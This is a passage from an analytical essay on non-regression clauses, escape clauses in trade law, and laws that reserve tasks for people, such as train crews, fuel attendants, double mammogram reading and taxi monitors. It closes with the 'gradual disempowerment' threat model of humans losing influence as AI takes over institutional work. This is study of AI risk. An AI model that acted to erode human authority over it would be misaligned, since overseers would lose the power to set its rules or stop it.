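A test like this can help with both mistakes and changed circumstances, because a state may offer a reason that nobody foresaw when the rule was written. But the committee has seldom pressed states for their reasons. Warwick found that its conclusions on individual countries mentioned retrogression only nine times in the five years after the 2007–08 financial crisis, although austerity severely affected the rights it oversees. The committee has about six hours to question each state. On average, five years passed between a rich country's entry into recession and the committee's published conclusions, by which time the government might have reversed the cuts or lost office.

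The committee also condemns "deliberately retrogressive" measures without making clear whether the state must have intended the harm or only the measure. If it must have intended the harm, almost no government will ever fail the test. Warwick gives the example of British austerity. The government plainly meant to cut spending, but it always maintained that the cuts were justified, and no public evidence shows that it intended to lower living standards.

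The committee has been stricter in individual complaints. In a 2017 housing case against Spain, where one of the complainants had applied unsuccessfully for social housing for twelve years, it applied the doctrine more rigorously than ever before, according to Warwick. At the session that ended in February 2025, the committee discontinued 42 of the 48 complaints it dealt with and found three violations, all concerning housing, UN Geneva (2025) reports. These figures are a poor measure of how strict the test is, since they include every kind of breach and a case may end because the family has found a home.

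Warwick wants the committee to accept forecasts and testimony from the people affected, so that it can assess a measure before all the damage is done. Timing probably matters more than the number of criteria. Hungary's Constitutional Court used a much shorter test, but it stopped the wells law because it ruled before the law took effect.

A test can also be too strict. Rangel of Public Citizen, a campaign group critical of trade agreements, found in *WTO General Exceptions* that governments had succeeded in two of 48 attempts to defend a measure under the World Trade Organization's general exceptions. These exceptions cover aims such as protecting health. The count includes only measures that another government thought worth challenging, so it overstates how often the exceptions fail. Still, a finance ministry that saw this record would hesitate to rely on the exceptions.

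*The Political Economy of WTO Exceptions* (2022) proposes a looser test, under which a measure would qualify if its main objective was permitted, even if it also protected local firms. Politicians could then win support from industries that want protection, but only by including that protection in a policy that serves the public. Applied to a ratchet, this test would allow more corrections but also more retreats, because the government chooses which objective to present as the main one.

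### Listing the acceptable reasons in advance

Congress took a different approach in 1987, when it added an "anti-backsliding" section to the Clean Water Act. The section forbids certain weaker discharge permits and then lists the exceptions, so an official does not have to weigh every reason afresh. GovInfo's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters* gives the statutory text. A permit may contain a weaker limit if:

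- (A) material and substantial changes to the plant since the permit was issued justify it;
- (B)(i) information is available that was not available when the permit was issued and would have justified a weaker limit then, but revised regulations, guidance and test methods do not count;
- (B)(ii) the agency made technical mistakes or misinterpreted the law in issuing the permit;
- (C) events outside the permit holder's control make it necessary, and no remedy is reasonably available;
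- (D) the permit holder has received one of several modifications for which the Act provides elsewhere;
- (E) the permit holder installed the required treatment equipment and ran it properly but still could not meet the limit, in which case the new limit may reflect what it achieved.

Whichever exception a company uses, the new limit must not be weaker than the national guidelines in force or cause the river to breach its water quality standard.

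Suppose that, before any national guidelines exist, a permit writer limits a factory's waste water to 2 milligrams of zinc per litre. The writer believes the factory releases 5 million litres a day, so the limit is 10 kilograms of zinc a day. Guidelines issued later would allow 20 kilograms a day, but releasing more than 14 kilograms would breach the river's standard.

| The factory's reason for asking | Exception | New daily limit |
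|---|---|---|
| The new guidelines allow 20 kg | None | 10 kg |
| A revised test method gives lower zinc readings | None | 10 kg |
| The writer miscopied the flow, which was always 8 million litres | Technical mistake | 14 kg, because the corrected figure of 16 kg would breach the river's standard |
| A large new production line raises the flow to 8 million litres | Change to the plant | At most 14 kg, if the change justifies it |
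| Properly run equipment cannot get below 13 kg | Equipment that falls short | 13 kg |

The first row shows why Congress excluded revised regulations from "new information". Without that exclusion, a later administration could weaken thousands of permits at once by rewriting its own guidelines. But the exclusion applies even when the new guidelines are based on better science, so this factory has to keep to 10 kilograms while a new competitor next door may be allowed more.

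The exception for mistakes covers only limits that a permit writer set case by case, like the one in the example. Limits that officials derived from a river's quality standard follow a partly separate route, described in guidance from the EPA, the federal environmental agency. An appeal court decision published by Justia, a legal database, concerned a similar rule on changing permits. That rule gives "errors in calculation" as its example of a technical mistake. A forecast that turns out wrong is not an error of that kind, though the later figures might count as new information.

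Companies can also create the facts that an exception requires. A factory might add a production line partly to escape an old limit, or withhold data when it applies for a permit and later present it as new. The two ceilings restrict what it can gain, but they also make the law less adaptable. In Montana, for example, trout streams are warming for reasons outside anyone's control. A company there could cite exception (C), but if the stream was already too warm to meet its standard, the second ceiling would probably still rule out a weaker limit on heat.

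### Choosing what may not fall

A drafter can avoid some exceptions by choosing carefully what the ratchet protects. Suppose the law lets factory A release 60 tonnes of soot a year and factory B, beside a housing estate, release 40. A reform tightens A's limit to 40 and loosens B's to 50. Each tonne from B reaches three times as many people as a tonne from A, so residents' exposure is A's tonnage plus three times B's.

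| What may not get worse | Before | After | Does the reform pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each provision | A: 60 tonnes, B: 40 tonnes | A: 40 tonnes, B: 50 tonnes | No, because B's limit is looser |
| The overall level | 100 tonnes | 90 tonnes | Yes |
| The result for residents | 60 + (3 × 40) = 180 | 40 + (3 × 50) = 190 | No |

A test that protects each provision separately is the easiest to apply, because a lawyer can compare two texts, but it blocks any exchange of one protection for another. An overall test permits exchanges, but it lets a government claim credit for an improvement that would have happened anyway. The Clean Water Act addresses this problem in a paragraph on dividing up the pollution a river can take. Officials may treat a revised allocation as new information, and so loosen one factory's limit, only if the total discharge falls. The fall must not come from a polluter that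 cut its discharge to comply with the Act or for reasons unrelated to water quality. For example, if one of three factories on a river goes bankrupt, officials cannot give its share to the other two.

A test based on results is closest to what most people care about, but it takes longest to apply. Warwick illustrates the difference with social housing. If a state repeals its housing guarantee, anyone can see the step back on the day of the vote. If the law stays the same while need outgrows the supply of homes, a complainant must gather years of evidence about waiting lists and show that the state was responsible. A government that wants to avoid blame can choose not to collect the data.

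After Hurricane Katrina, a fixed baseline in American voting law became too easy to meet, the opposite of the problem critics of ratchets usually describe. New Orleans's population fell from about 460,000 to 171,000 by one estimate. Between 27% and 48% of its voters were displaced, and about three quarters of those were black. Under Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act, officials compared Louisiana's emergency voting plan with the rules from before the storm. In *Reconstructing Section 5*, Williams (2007) argues that almost any plan would have passed, since the old rules could no longer work in a ruined city.

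For example, if 100 black voters could take part before the storm, but only 30 could do so afterwards under the old rules and 50 under the emergency plan, the plan would improve on the old rules by 20 voters but still leave half of the original voters unable to take part. Williams proposes that after a disaster officials should draw up a model plan that would preserve minority voters' influence, and reject any real plan that falls short of it. But officials would have to invent this baseline, and both sides could dispute it. Williams would therefore keep the usual comparison with the existing rules wherever those rules still work.

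### Limits of time and scale

A sunset clause ends a ratchet on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Under a scheduled review, the legislature has to look at the ratchet again, but the rule continues if nobody acts. Legislatures often fail to act, so this default matters. Let g be the chance that the ratchet still deserves to stand on the date, B the loss if a good ratchet lapses, and D the loss if a bad one continues. In a deadlocked legislature, the sunset is the better choice only if

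gB < (1 − g)D.

If there is a 70% chance that the ratchet is still good, a sunset makes sense only when keeping a bad ratchet would do more than 2.3 times as much harm as losing a good one. That is unlikely for a rule protecting groundwater, because a later government could not clean up the water by restoring the law. It is more plausible for a ratchet on foreign ownership of shops.

Both devices help most with rules that have gone out of date, and a sunset also returns the choice to later electorates. But a minority too small to repeal the rule may be able to block its renewal or demand something in return for its votes. Renewal can also become a formality. Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act was temporary, and in 2006 Congress renewed it for another 25 years without updating the coverage formula. The formula relied on data from the 1960s and 1970s, which was a large part of why the Supreme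 Court struck it down in 2013. A duty to publish fresh evidence before each renewal would have made the formula's age harder to ignore, though it might not have changed the ruling.

For experiments, an exemption for pilot schemes is a more direct remedy. It lets a government loosen a rule in a few places for a limited time, after which the old rule returns automatically. But the size of a pilot is hard to choose. Suppose that 2 factories in every 100 have a serious accident each year, and a regulator suspects that inspections make no difference. The regulator suspends them at 100 factories for a year and compares these with 100 others. If the accident rate in fact rises by half without inspections, the regulator should expect three accidents instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. With 10,000 factories in each group, the regulator should expect 300 instead of 200. That gap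 is more than four times its standard deviation, so the regulator would almost certainly notice it, but the pilot would have caused about 100 serious accidents.

Pilot exemptions work best where results are frequent and each failure does little harm, as with late deliveries or minor billing errors. For rarer dangers, the regulator might count near misses instead of failures. A government could abuse a pilot by renewing it every year or extending it to nine out of ten districts. The law can prevent this by capping the share of the country a pilot may cover and forbidding renewal until an independent reviewer has published the results.

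### Paying to leave

Trade agreements often contain an escape clause, which lets a country suspend or change a commitment under stated conditions. The country may have to compensate the trading partners who lose, usually by opening another market to them. Escape clauses mainly reduce the loss of policy space.

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model two governments that face unpredictable demands for protection from their own industries. Suppose that breaking the agreement is worth 2 to a government in an ordinary year and 30 after a sudden surge of imports, and that keeping the agreement alive is worth 20. If the penalty for using the escape clause is 1, the government uses it every year and the agreement means little. If the penalty is 25, the government never uses the clause, but it abandons the whole agreement when imports surge,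 because the 30 it gains is more than the 20 it loses. If the penalty is anywhere between 2 and 20, the government keeps its promise in ordinary years, accepts the penalty when imports surge, and then returns to the agreement.

The history of the GATT, the old world trade agreement, fits the prediction that governments use easier exits more than harder ones. Its escape clause required a country to compensate exporters or accept retaliation, and governments invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used antidumping rules, which allow duties on goods sold at unfairly low prices and require no compensation, more than 2,000 times from 1970 onwards. In the Uruguay Round, completed in 1994, negotiators tried to bring governments back to the escape clause by largely ruling out retaliation for the first three years of each use. Bown (2002), in *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?*,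 notes that many of the new rules seemed to make the clause more appealing, yet it remained unpopular. Drafters who attach conditions to one exception therefore have to check that governments can't avoid them by using another.

Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make states willing to promise more. This is the option value from the earlier example of a ten-year reform, applied to a treaty. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tested the idea on antidumping laws. Countries that had such a law, and so could use the escape clause, were more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs and charged lower tariffs in practice. The study corrects for the possibility that countries already planning to open their markets adopt these laws first, though such corrections are never certain. Baccini and co-authors compared a large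 number of preferential trade agreements and likewise found that deeper agreements tend to be more flexible.

These exits do not seem to have made the promises worthless. Jakubik and Piermartini (2019) studied how WTO members responded to import surges between 1996 and 2011. They estimate that members would have been 4.5 times as likely to raise tariffs if they had been free to do so. Tighter limits did push some governments towards antidumping duties and similar measures, so some of the protection continued in another form.

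A government may exaggerate the domestic political pressure it faces to justify using an escape clause, since its trading partners cannot observe that pressure. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger 2005) shows that a compulsory waiting period before a country may use the clause again can leave everyone better off, because a government that can use it only once in several years will save it for a real emergency.

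The General Agreement on Trade in Services also has a permanent exit. The treaty wording in Law Insider's *Common use of Modification of Schedules Clause in Contracts* requires three months' notice and talks with any member that stands to lose. The parties must try to keep the general level of commitments as favourable to trade as before, a version of the overall-level test. The United States used this exit after losing a dispute over online gambling, a service it said it had never meant to open. According to USTR, the US trade office, it looked for other services in which to offer new commitments. But USTR (2007) also argued that no member had bargained for access to American gambling or could reasonably have expected it, which would reduce the compensation due. Members that had won the dispute had reason to disagree. The exit can therefore correct an unintended commitment, but the two sides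 still have to settle how much compensation is due.

Under a similar clause, the city that wanted its sewage monopoly back could restore it if the national government opened some other service to foreign firms. Firms in that other industry would then bear much of the cost of the city's decision, though they may have had no part in it. Such a clause also suits environmental rules poorly. Compensating a trading partner does not help people who drink from a polluted aquifer, and a rich government could pay to escape almost any obligation.

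### Does a right to derogate make the rule useless?

Some treaty wording lets a state excuse itself so freely that it has promised nothing. Mitchell and Munro found a small number of trade agreements in which the non-regression clause is "subject to" the state's right to regulate, or "without prejudice to" it. If that right includes a general freedom to lower environmental protection, the agreement permits every step back. In the notation used earlier, J always holds, so there is no ratchet.

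Mitchell and Munro doubt that a tribunal would accept this reading, because adjudicators try not to interpret a clause so that it has no practical meaning. The tribunal would probably look for a middle position that lets the state keep part of its freedom. But nobody would know which part until the ruling, so a cautious government might still drop a sound reform, while a bolder government might risk adopting a bad one. Early clauses on "fair and equitable treatment" were similarly vague, and states had to redraft them after tribunals reached results nobody had anticipated.

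Canada and the EU took the opposite approach in a joint statement on their own agreement, declaring that the right to regulate does not override their promise not to lower environmental protection to encourage trade or investment. This prevents the right to regulate from emptying the promise, but a government with a good reason to lower protection has no exception to rely on.

A clause without exceptions can also have odd effects elsewhere in a treaty. When the EU challenged Ukraine's ban on exporting timber, it argued that Ukraine could have chosen measures that restricted trade less. Ukraine replied that replacing the ban with a milder measure would breach the non-regression clause. The panel accepted that the clause could be relevant but decided the point on other grounds. If Ukraine's argument had succeeded, a state could have used the clause to defend almost any existing trade barrier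 with an environmental purpose.

The sceptic's objection is much weaker against a conditional exception, because a state can fail to meet the conditions. Hungary's government had the chance to justify its wells law and lost because saving paperwork was not an acceptable reason. Germany lost the *Dogan* case because it had ignored individual circumstances. A treaty could likewise allow a step back only if the state shows that it compared the alternatives, that the law had stopped working as intended or circumstances had changed, and that the change goes no further than the problem requires. Such a clause could still block a repeal like Ontario's and allow a cut like Czechia's.

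## What have laws that reserve tasks for people cost?

Some laws require a person to do a job, or to be present while a machine does it, even after the machine can work without help. A legislature can normally repeal these laws with an ordinary vote, so they are not one-way ratchets. But they share a fault with Hungary's well permits, which is that they specify who does the work instead of what the work should achieve. They can therefore block task reallocation, the movement of work from people to machines or back, long after the original reason for the law no longer applies.

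The cost of a law that reserves a task for people depends on what the person still contributes. As with legal ratchets, the best evidence comes from places that never had such a law or later dropped it.

### Firemen on trains without fires

In 1907 Arkansas required freight trains of 25 or more cars, on all but the shortest railways, to carry a crew of six: an engineer, a conductor, three brakemen and a fireman, who tended the boiler. A 1913 law required crews of the same size for moving cars around in cities. All locomotives ran on steam at the time, so the laws added only one brakeman or helper to the crew a railway needed anyway.

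A diesel locomotive has no fire to tend. When the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Railroad bought its first diesels in the 1930s, it hired one engineer for each, Time reported, and installed a "dead man's control" that stopped the train if the engineer let go of the throttle. But in 1937 the railways and the firemen's union agreed to keep firemen on diesels, and the agreement lasted until the 1960s.

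By 1959 the railways wanted to set crew sizes by themselves. The unions insisted that a fireman was still useful as a second lookout and could make repairs while the train was moving. The U.S. Supreme Court later recounted that the dispute nearly led to a national rail strike in 1963, before Congress sent it to arbitration. President Kennedy accepted that the railways needed fewer workers but wanted the public to share the burden with those who lost their jobs. The arbitrators let the railways remove firemen from 90% of diesel crews and let the union choose which crews would keep them.

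In 1966 the Supreme Court held that this award did not override state crew laws, so Arkansas kept its crews of six while the same railways used smaller crews in every neighbouring state. A railway spokesman had told senators that crew laws in 13 states protected about 26% of firemen's jobs on freight trains and in rail yards.

The railways went back to court and put the cost of the two Arkansas laws at $7.6 million a year, or very roughly $75 million at today's prices. In *Chicago, Rock Island and Pacific Railroad Co. v. Hardin* (1967), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas said this figure covered the extra men's wages but ignored some offsetting costs. The judges thought the net cost would still be very heavy. Trains also lost time picking up extra men near the state line and dropping them off.

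The national safety figures were inconclusive. Railway accidents rose and casualties fell from 1964 to 1966, after the award had reduced crews in much of the country, but both trends had begun earlier. Seventeen short railways in Arkansas that were exempt from the laws offered a better comparison. They ran the same equipment with crews of two to six, apparently without safety problems. The court found that the fireman and the third brakeman had generally stopped doing significant safety work by the mid-1950s, and it struck down both laws.

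A year later the Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding in *Locomotive Firemen v. Chicago R. I. & Pac. R. Co* (1968) that legislatures should decide whether extra crew members make trains safer and are worth their cost. That division of work between judges and lawmakers is defensible, but it left nobody in Arkansas with a duty to look at the evidence. In 1958 the state's voters had rejected a measure directed at the laws.

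New York eventually repealed most of a similar law. Its Public Service Commission studied the law in 1960 and recommended repeal because it no longer contributed much to safety. The state waited until 1966 to act, and it still required locomotive firemen, whose original job had disappeared with steam engines.

### The second person on a modern freight train

The average train crew fell from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s. The engineer drives, and the conductor manages the train and deals with breakdowns. Some railways have since moved to one person. In July 2013 a one-person train derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, and the burning oil killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the American safety regulator, proposed a minimum crew of two in 2016, withdrew the proposal in 2019 and adopted a revised version in 2024. A federal appeal court upheld the rule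 by two votes to one in August 2026.

When the FRA withdrew its first proposal, it said its accident data did not establish that one-person crews were less safe. The 2024 rule did not rest on a direct comparison of accident rates either. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026) lists the evidence the agency relied on. Some trains had grown to nearly three miles long, and the rate of accidents caused by human error had risen by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022. Positive Train Control, an automatic braking system, sometimes failed and did not perform eight of the conductor's safety functions. Railway workers also described disasters that a second crew member had prevented. In one case, a conductor ran onto the front of the engine to warn a child off the track.

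Those accounts are good evidence that a second person sometimes saves a life. The rise in human error is weaker evidence, because most of the trains already had two people on board. The dissenting judge objected that the agency had not linked these accidents to crew size. The majority replied that the agency would have to wait for trains to crash before it could be statistically certain.

The majority's point has some mathematical support. Suppose that trains with two people have one disaster in every 100 million miles. If one-person trains were equally dangerous, the chance that they would run m hundred million miles without a disaster is

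e⁻ᵐ,

which falls to 5% only when m reaches 3. A railway would thus need 300 million miles without a disaster before it could be 95% confident that its one-person trains were no worse. No small railway could collect that much evidence, so here too, as with pilot schemes for rare dangers, a regulator has to rely partly on near misses.

The 2024 rule is much easier to relax than the Arkansas laws were. A large railway may use one-person crews if it submits a risk assessment and the FRA, after 60 days of public comment, concludes that the arrangement is "as safe or safer" than a crew of two. The railway must then report safety data every year. Smaller railways that carry no hazardous materials can start using one-person crews by giving notice and adopting certain safety rules. Some may continue older one-person operations even with such materials.

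The cost therefore depends on how readily the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) approves one-person crews. The railways complained that the agency had ignored the wages of conductors they would not otherwise have employed. The Yale Journal on Regulation explains that the court discounted these costs partly because the FRA might approve such crews. If the FRA rejected every application, the railways would bear nearly the full cost of a ban, and this reason for discounting it would no longer apply.

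Both sides still argue in terms of safety. The National Taxpayers Union, which supported the railways in court, says in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that one-person crews have been operating safely. The engineers' union BLET called the ruling an "important victory for railroad safety" and praised the Trump administration for defending a rule inherited from the previous administration.

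### Who may pump fuel

New Jersey's Retail Gasoline Dispensing Safety Act banned drivers from filling their own tanks in 1949. Its stated purpose was to protect consumers from a flammable liquid, but econlife (2026), a blog by a New Jersey resident, gives another reason. Fuel then sold for 21.9 cents a gallon, and a station owner had planned to offer self-service at 18.9 cents. On this account, the law protected other stations from a competitor charging about 14% less.

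Bans on self-service gasoline were once common. Johnson and Romeo (2000), in *The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market*, count 23 states that had one in 1968. By 1992 only New Jersey and Oregon still did, and close to 80% of the fuel sold nationwide was self-service. Most legislatures evidently concluded that the danger was manageable and changed the law. Johnson and Romeo also found that the two remaining bans slowed the spread of convenience stores that sell fuel, so the bans affected which kinds of business could survive as well as who pumped the fuel.

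The effect of self-service bans on gasoline prices is hard to measure by comparing states, because taxes and transport costs differ. A better test became possible in 2018, when Oregon allowed self-service in counties with fewer than 40,000 people. *Self‐service bans and gasoline prices* (Melo, 2024) compared price changes in those counties with price changes where the rule stayed the same. For example, if prices rose by 10 cents a gallon where the rule stayed the same but by only 5.6 cents where self-service became legal, the repeal would have saved drivers 4.4 cents a gallon.

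That was Melo's estimate in an earlier version of the study, which Marginal Revolution's *Poor New Jersey the benefits of self-service gasoline* (2022) quotes. It comes to about $90 a year for a household with three drivers. A station that sells a million gallons a year would take in $44,000 less, close to the pay of one full-time attendant.

Self-service saves a driver 66 cents on a 15-gallon fill, and many people would pay that to stay in the car on a wet night, or because a disability makes the pump hard to use. An econlife writer likes the New Jersey law. But a preference for full service is a reason to let stations offer an attendant, but not to require one, since a ban on self-service also charges drivers who would rather pump their own gas. The estimate comes from rural counties, where a station may have few customers for each attendant, so the saving in a city could be smaller.

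In 2023 Oregon extended self-service to the whole state. In the more populous counties, stations must still staff at least half of their pumps, and they may not charge less at the self-service pumps. Drivers can now choose, but because fuel costs the same at both, they cannot see how much the attendant adds to the price. New Jersey's ban on self-service was still in force in April 2026.

### Two doctors for each mammogram

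A single doctor reading hundreds of breast scans will miss some cancers, so many screening programmes use two. Germany's national screening directive requires two doctors to read each scan independently. Swedish programmes also traditionally use two breast radiologists, but the rules there allowed a trial in which only one person read some of the scans.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, according to Lund University, an AI system gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The system also marked suspicious areas for them to look at.

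| Result in MASAI | Two readers without AI | One or two readers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | Baseline | 29% more |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| False alarms per 1,000 women without cancer | 15 | 15 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Screen readings by radiologists | Baseline | 44% fewer |

Finding more cancers doesn't always help, because some would never have harmed the patient. Cancers that appear between screenings are a better test of whether the readers missed something dangerous. ecancer describes the result as a 12% reduction in these cancers, but with about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 cases against 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial is strong evidence that the new arrangement was no worse, but only weak evidence that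 it prevented such cancers.

In the German study, PRAIM, two radiologists still read every scan, as the directive requires, but they could choose to use an AI system that labelled some scans as normal and warned them if they seemed to have overlooked a suspicious one. Eisemann and colleagues published the results in 2025, covering 463,094 women at 12 sites. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. They called back 37.4 women per 1,000 for further tests with AI and 38.3 without. Subtracting the cancers leaves 30.7 false alarms per 1,000 with AI and 32.6 without.

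PRAIM was much larger than MASAI, but its comparison is less reliable than a randomized one because radiologists chose when to use the AI. It also could not show whether one of the two readers had become unnecessary, because it always used both.

| Who reads the scan | Tested in MASAI or PRAIM? |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | Yes, as the comparison in both |
| Two people with AI help on every scan | Yes, in PRAIM |
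| One person for lower-risk scans and two for higher-risk ones, with AI help | Yes, in MASAI |
| One person with AI help on every scan | No |
| AI alone for lower-risk scans, people for the rest | No |
| AI alone for every scan | No |

In the MASAI trial, two people still read the scans most likely to show cancer. The medical reference service epocrates therefore goes a little too far in concluding that "AI-enabled single reading" may be a viable alternative to double reading. The trial also had no group in which two people read every scan with AI help, so it cannot show how many more cancers a second reader would have found among the scans that only one person read.

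The trial allows a rough estimate of how many extra readings a strict two-reader rule requires. Screening 100,000 women takes 200,000 readings under such a rule and would take about 112,000 under the Swedish arrangement. If the results carried over to Germany, its directive would require about 88,000 extra readings for every 100,000 women, without catching more cancers. Because breast radiologists are scarce, some other patients would wait longer for a diagnosis.

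### A monitor in the driverless taxi

On 1 October 2026 the Minneapolis city council voted to require a person in every driverless taxi. An early version of the plan called for human "safety monitors" paid at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Supporters cited both safety and the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers (MPR News, *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions*, 2026). Hughes, in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos* (2026), thought jobs were the larger concern. The mayor, Jacob Frey, vetoed the ordinance, and the council failed to override the veto on a 7–5 vote (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*). The ordinance's backers plan to try again.

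State legislators have proposed similar rules. KJAN's *Autonomous cars in Iowa would need human drivers under proposed bills* describes one for commercial vehicles, and Safety+Health's *California bill would require human operators in autonomous delivery vehicles* describes another for delivery vehicles. The Florida House of Representatives' *HB 1469* (2026) would require a licensed operator on board for certain activities. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill on heavy trucks in 2023. When legislators reintroduced that bill, the Teamsters union, which backed it, spoke of protecting "public safety and good jobs," California Globe reports.

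The latest independent crash comparison, released in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's driverless taxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) puts the distance driven at about 50 million miles. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives crash-rate reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception.

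Waymo's own figures are more favorable. The company says its cars had 841 fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That works out to about 185 such crashes over 271 million miles, against an expected 1,026. The expected number depends on which human drivers Waymo uses for comparison. The independent study also has problems, because crash data on driverless cars are harder to sort through than data on human drivers, as Hughes (2026) points out in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*.

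Both comparisons are between driverless cars and ordinary ones, but the Minneapolis ordinance raised the question of what a monitor would add to a driverless car. The crash rate limits how much that could be. If a monitor costs $16 an hour and the car averages 15 miles an hour, a million miles takes about 66,700 hours and costs $1.07 million in wages. Even if the monitor prevented all 1.28 crashes over that distance, the city's passengers would pay about $830,000 for each crash prevented, and many of those crashes would be minor.

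The ordinance could also have made the streets more dangerous. If the wages had made Waymo leave the city and its passengers had gone back to human drivers, there would have been 2.78 more crashes per million miles, based on the institute's averages. That estimate is uncertain because Minneapolis has much harsher winters than any of the four cities named above.

Crash rates leave out some of the harm. Driverless taxis have got in the way of emergency crews, according to Trevellyan (2026), in *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*, and a monitor in the car could drive it out of a fire engine's path if it stalled. A bill that California's legislature sent to the governor in 2026 would instead address the problem by setting standards for the staff who assist the cars remotely or come out to incidents. They would have to be in the United States and hold a California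 licence for the type of vehicle, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis mentions a staffing ratio for passenger services. One person could then help several cars, which is much cheaper than putting someone in each, but a remote assistant may be no use if the car loses its connection.

### Safety, jobs and a way to notice change

In each American case, supporters of the law spoke of safety, but somebody also stood to gain income from it.

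| Rule | Declared purpose | Who else gained | What could reveal that the purpose had lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-person crews in Arkansas | Safety | Railway workers | Nothing in the laws themselves |
| Two-person crews since 2024 | Safety | Railway workers | Applications for exemption and yearly data from approved railways |
| Attendants at fuel pumps | Safety | Attendants and established stations | Nothing in New Jersey; the rural counties in Oregon |
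| Two readers in Germany | Fewer missed cancers | Nobody obvious, as radiologists are scarce | Trials, if the rules allow one reader |
| Monitors in Minneapolis | Safety and drivers' jobs | Drivers and monitors | The council's sponsors pointed to no test |

A safety argument for a rule can be true even if the rule also protects jobs. The conductor who saved the child was also protecting a job when the unions asked for two-person crews. But a rule that serves both purposes is harder to end, because a study of accidents cannot settle whether a town should protect its taxi drivers. In 1967 the defenders of the Arkansas laws argued that even if the required crews no longer made trains safer, the laws could stand as economic legislation. The trial court refused to consider this argument because earlier courts had always treated the laws as safety measures.

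If the aim is to protect workers, paying them directly is likely to cost less than preserving the task. Payments to a displaced fireman end when he retires or finds other work, but under a law requiring a fireman, each one who retires must be replaced by another with a job to defend. Kennedy's proposal that the public share the burden was a step toward direct payment.

Accountability played a smaller part in these disputes than safety or jobs, but arguments based on it are harder to test. A New York legislator who opposes driverless taxis told Jefferson, a Streetsblog reporter, that "some things" should be "left to human judgment" and that driving was one of them. She also doubted that the cars were safe. A lower crash rate would address that doubt, but not the claim that a person should make the decision whatever the machine can do. A rule based on that claim doesn't depend on a fact that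 could change, so it needs a different kind of justification.

For rules justified on factual grounds, nearly all the useful evidence came from places where the rule did not apply. Arkansas exempted short railways, Oregon exempted rural counties, and Sweden had a randomised group with fewer readers. A uniform rule removes such comparisons. According to the Cato Institute, China, India and Brazil all ban self-service fuel, and because none of them has changed its policy, the cost of the bans there is hard to measure.

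## Would a legal floor on human authority over AI block useful changes in who does what?

A human-authority floor is a legal minimum on the decisions, or the kinds of power, that people must keep rather than hand to AI systems. A floor on decisions would work much like the laws on train crews and fuel pumps, and like them would probably stay in force after the reasons for it had gone. A floor on power, such as the power to set an AI system's rules or to stop using it, would leave far more freedom to move work between people and machines. The main argument for either kind is that people could lose influence once nobody needs their work, so the case for a floor doesn't depend on people doing the work better.

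### How people could lose influence one handover at a time

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people to function. Voting and consumer choice matter, but a state also needs people to pay its taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. If it treats them badly enough, it risks strikes, refusals or revolt. States that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them.

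AI could reduce this dependence without anyone intending it. A benefits agency might automate its letters, then its routine claims and then its fraud checks, while the tax office and the police do the same. Each step saves money or shortens a queue but removes some officials who might have questioned a cruel instruction. Kulveit and colleagues think that enough of these steps could cause a permanent loss of human influence, even if every AI system does what its owner asks. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted laws, advised ministers and carried the laws out.

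Suppose that 100 agencies can each gain 3 by handing a task to AI, and that each handover does harm worth 5 to human influence, spread evenly over all 100. An agency that acts alone gains 3 and bears only 0.05 in harm, so it goes ahead. If all 100 do so, each gains 3 and bears 5. A shared floor that prevented the handovers would leave them all better off, as a shared pollution rule does for neighbours competing for factories. But if each handover does harm worth only 2, the same floor leaves every agency worse off by 1. Nobody can yet say which figure is closer to the real harm. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some things to measure, such as the share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes, but they admit that measuring the loss of influence is hard.

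Some critics accept that there is pressure to automate but doubt that it will disempower people. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a partly sympathetic critique, praises the original paper's treatment of competition and its warning that culture may change for the worse once it no longer has to keep people productive. An optimist can answer that people could own shares in AI companies, governments could tax those companies, and voters could use the state to restrain the market. Kulveit replies in *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that each answer is reasonable alone but relies on another part of society that also needs people less and less. For instance, if most citizens live on state payments, the state gains leverage over them while they lose leverage over it.

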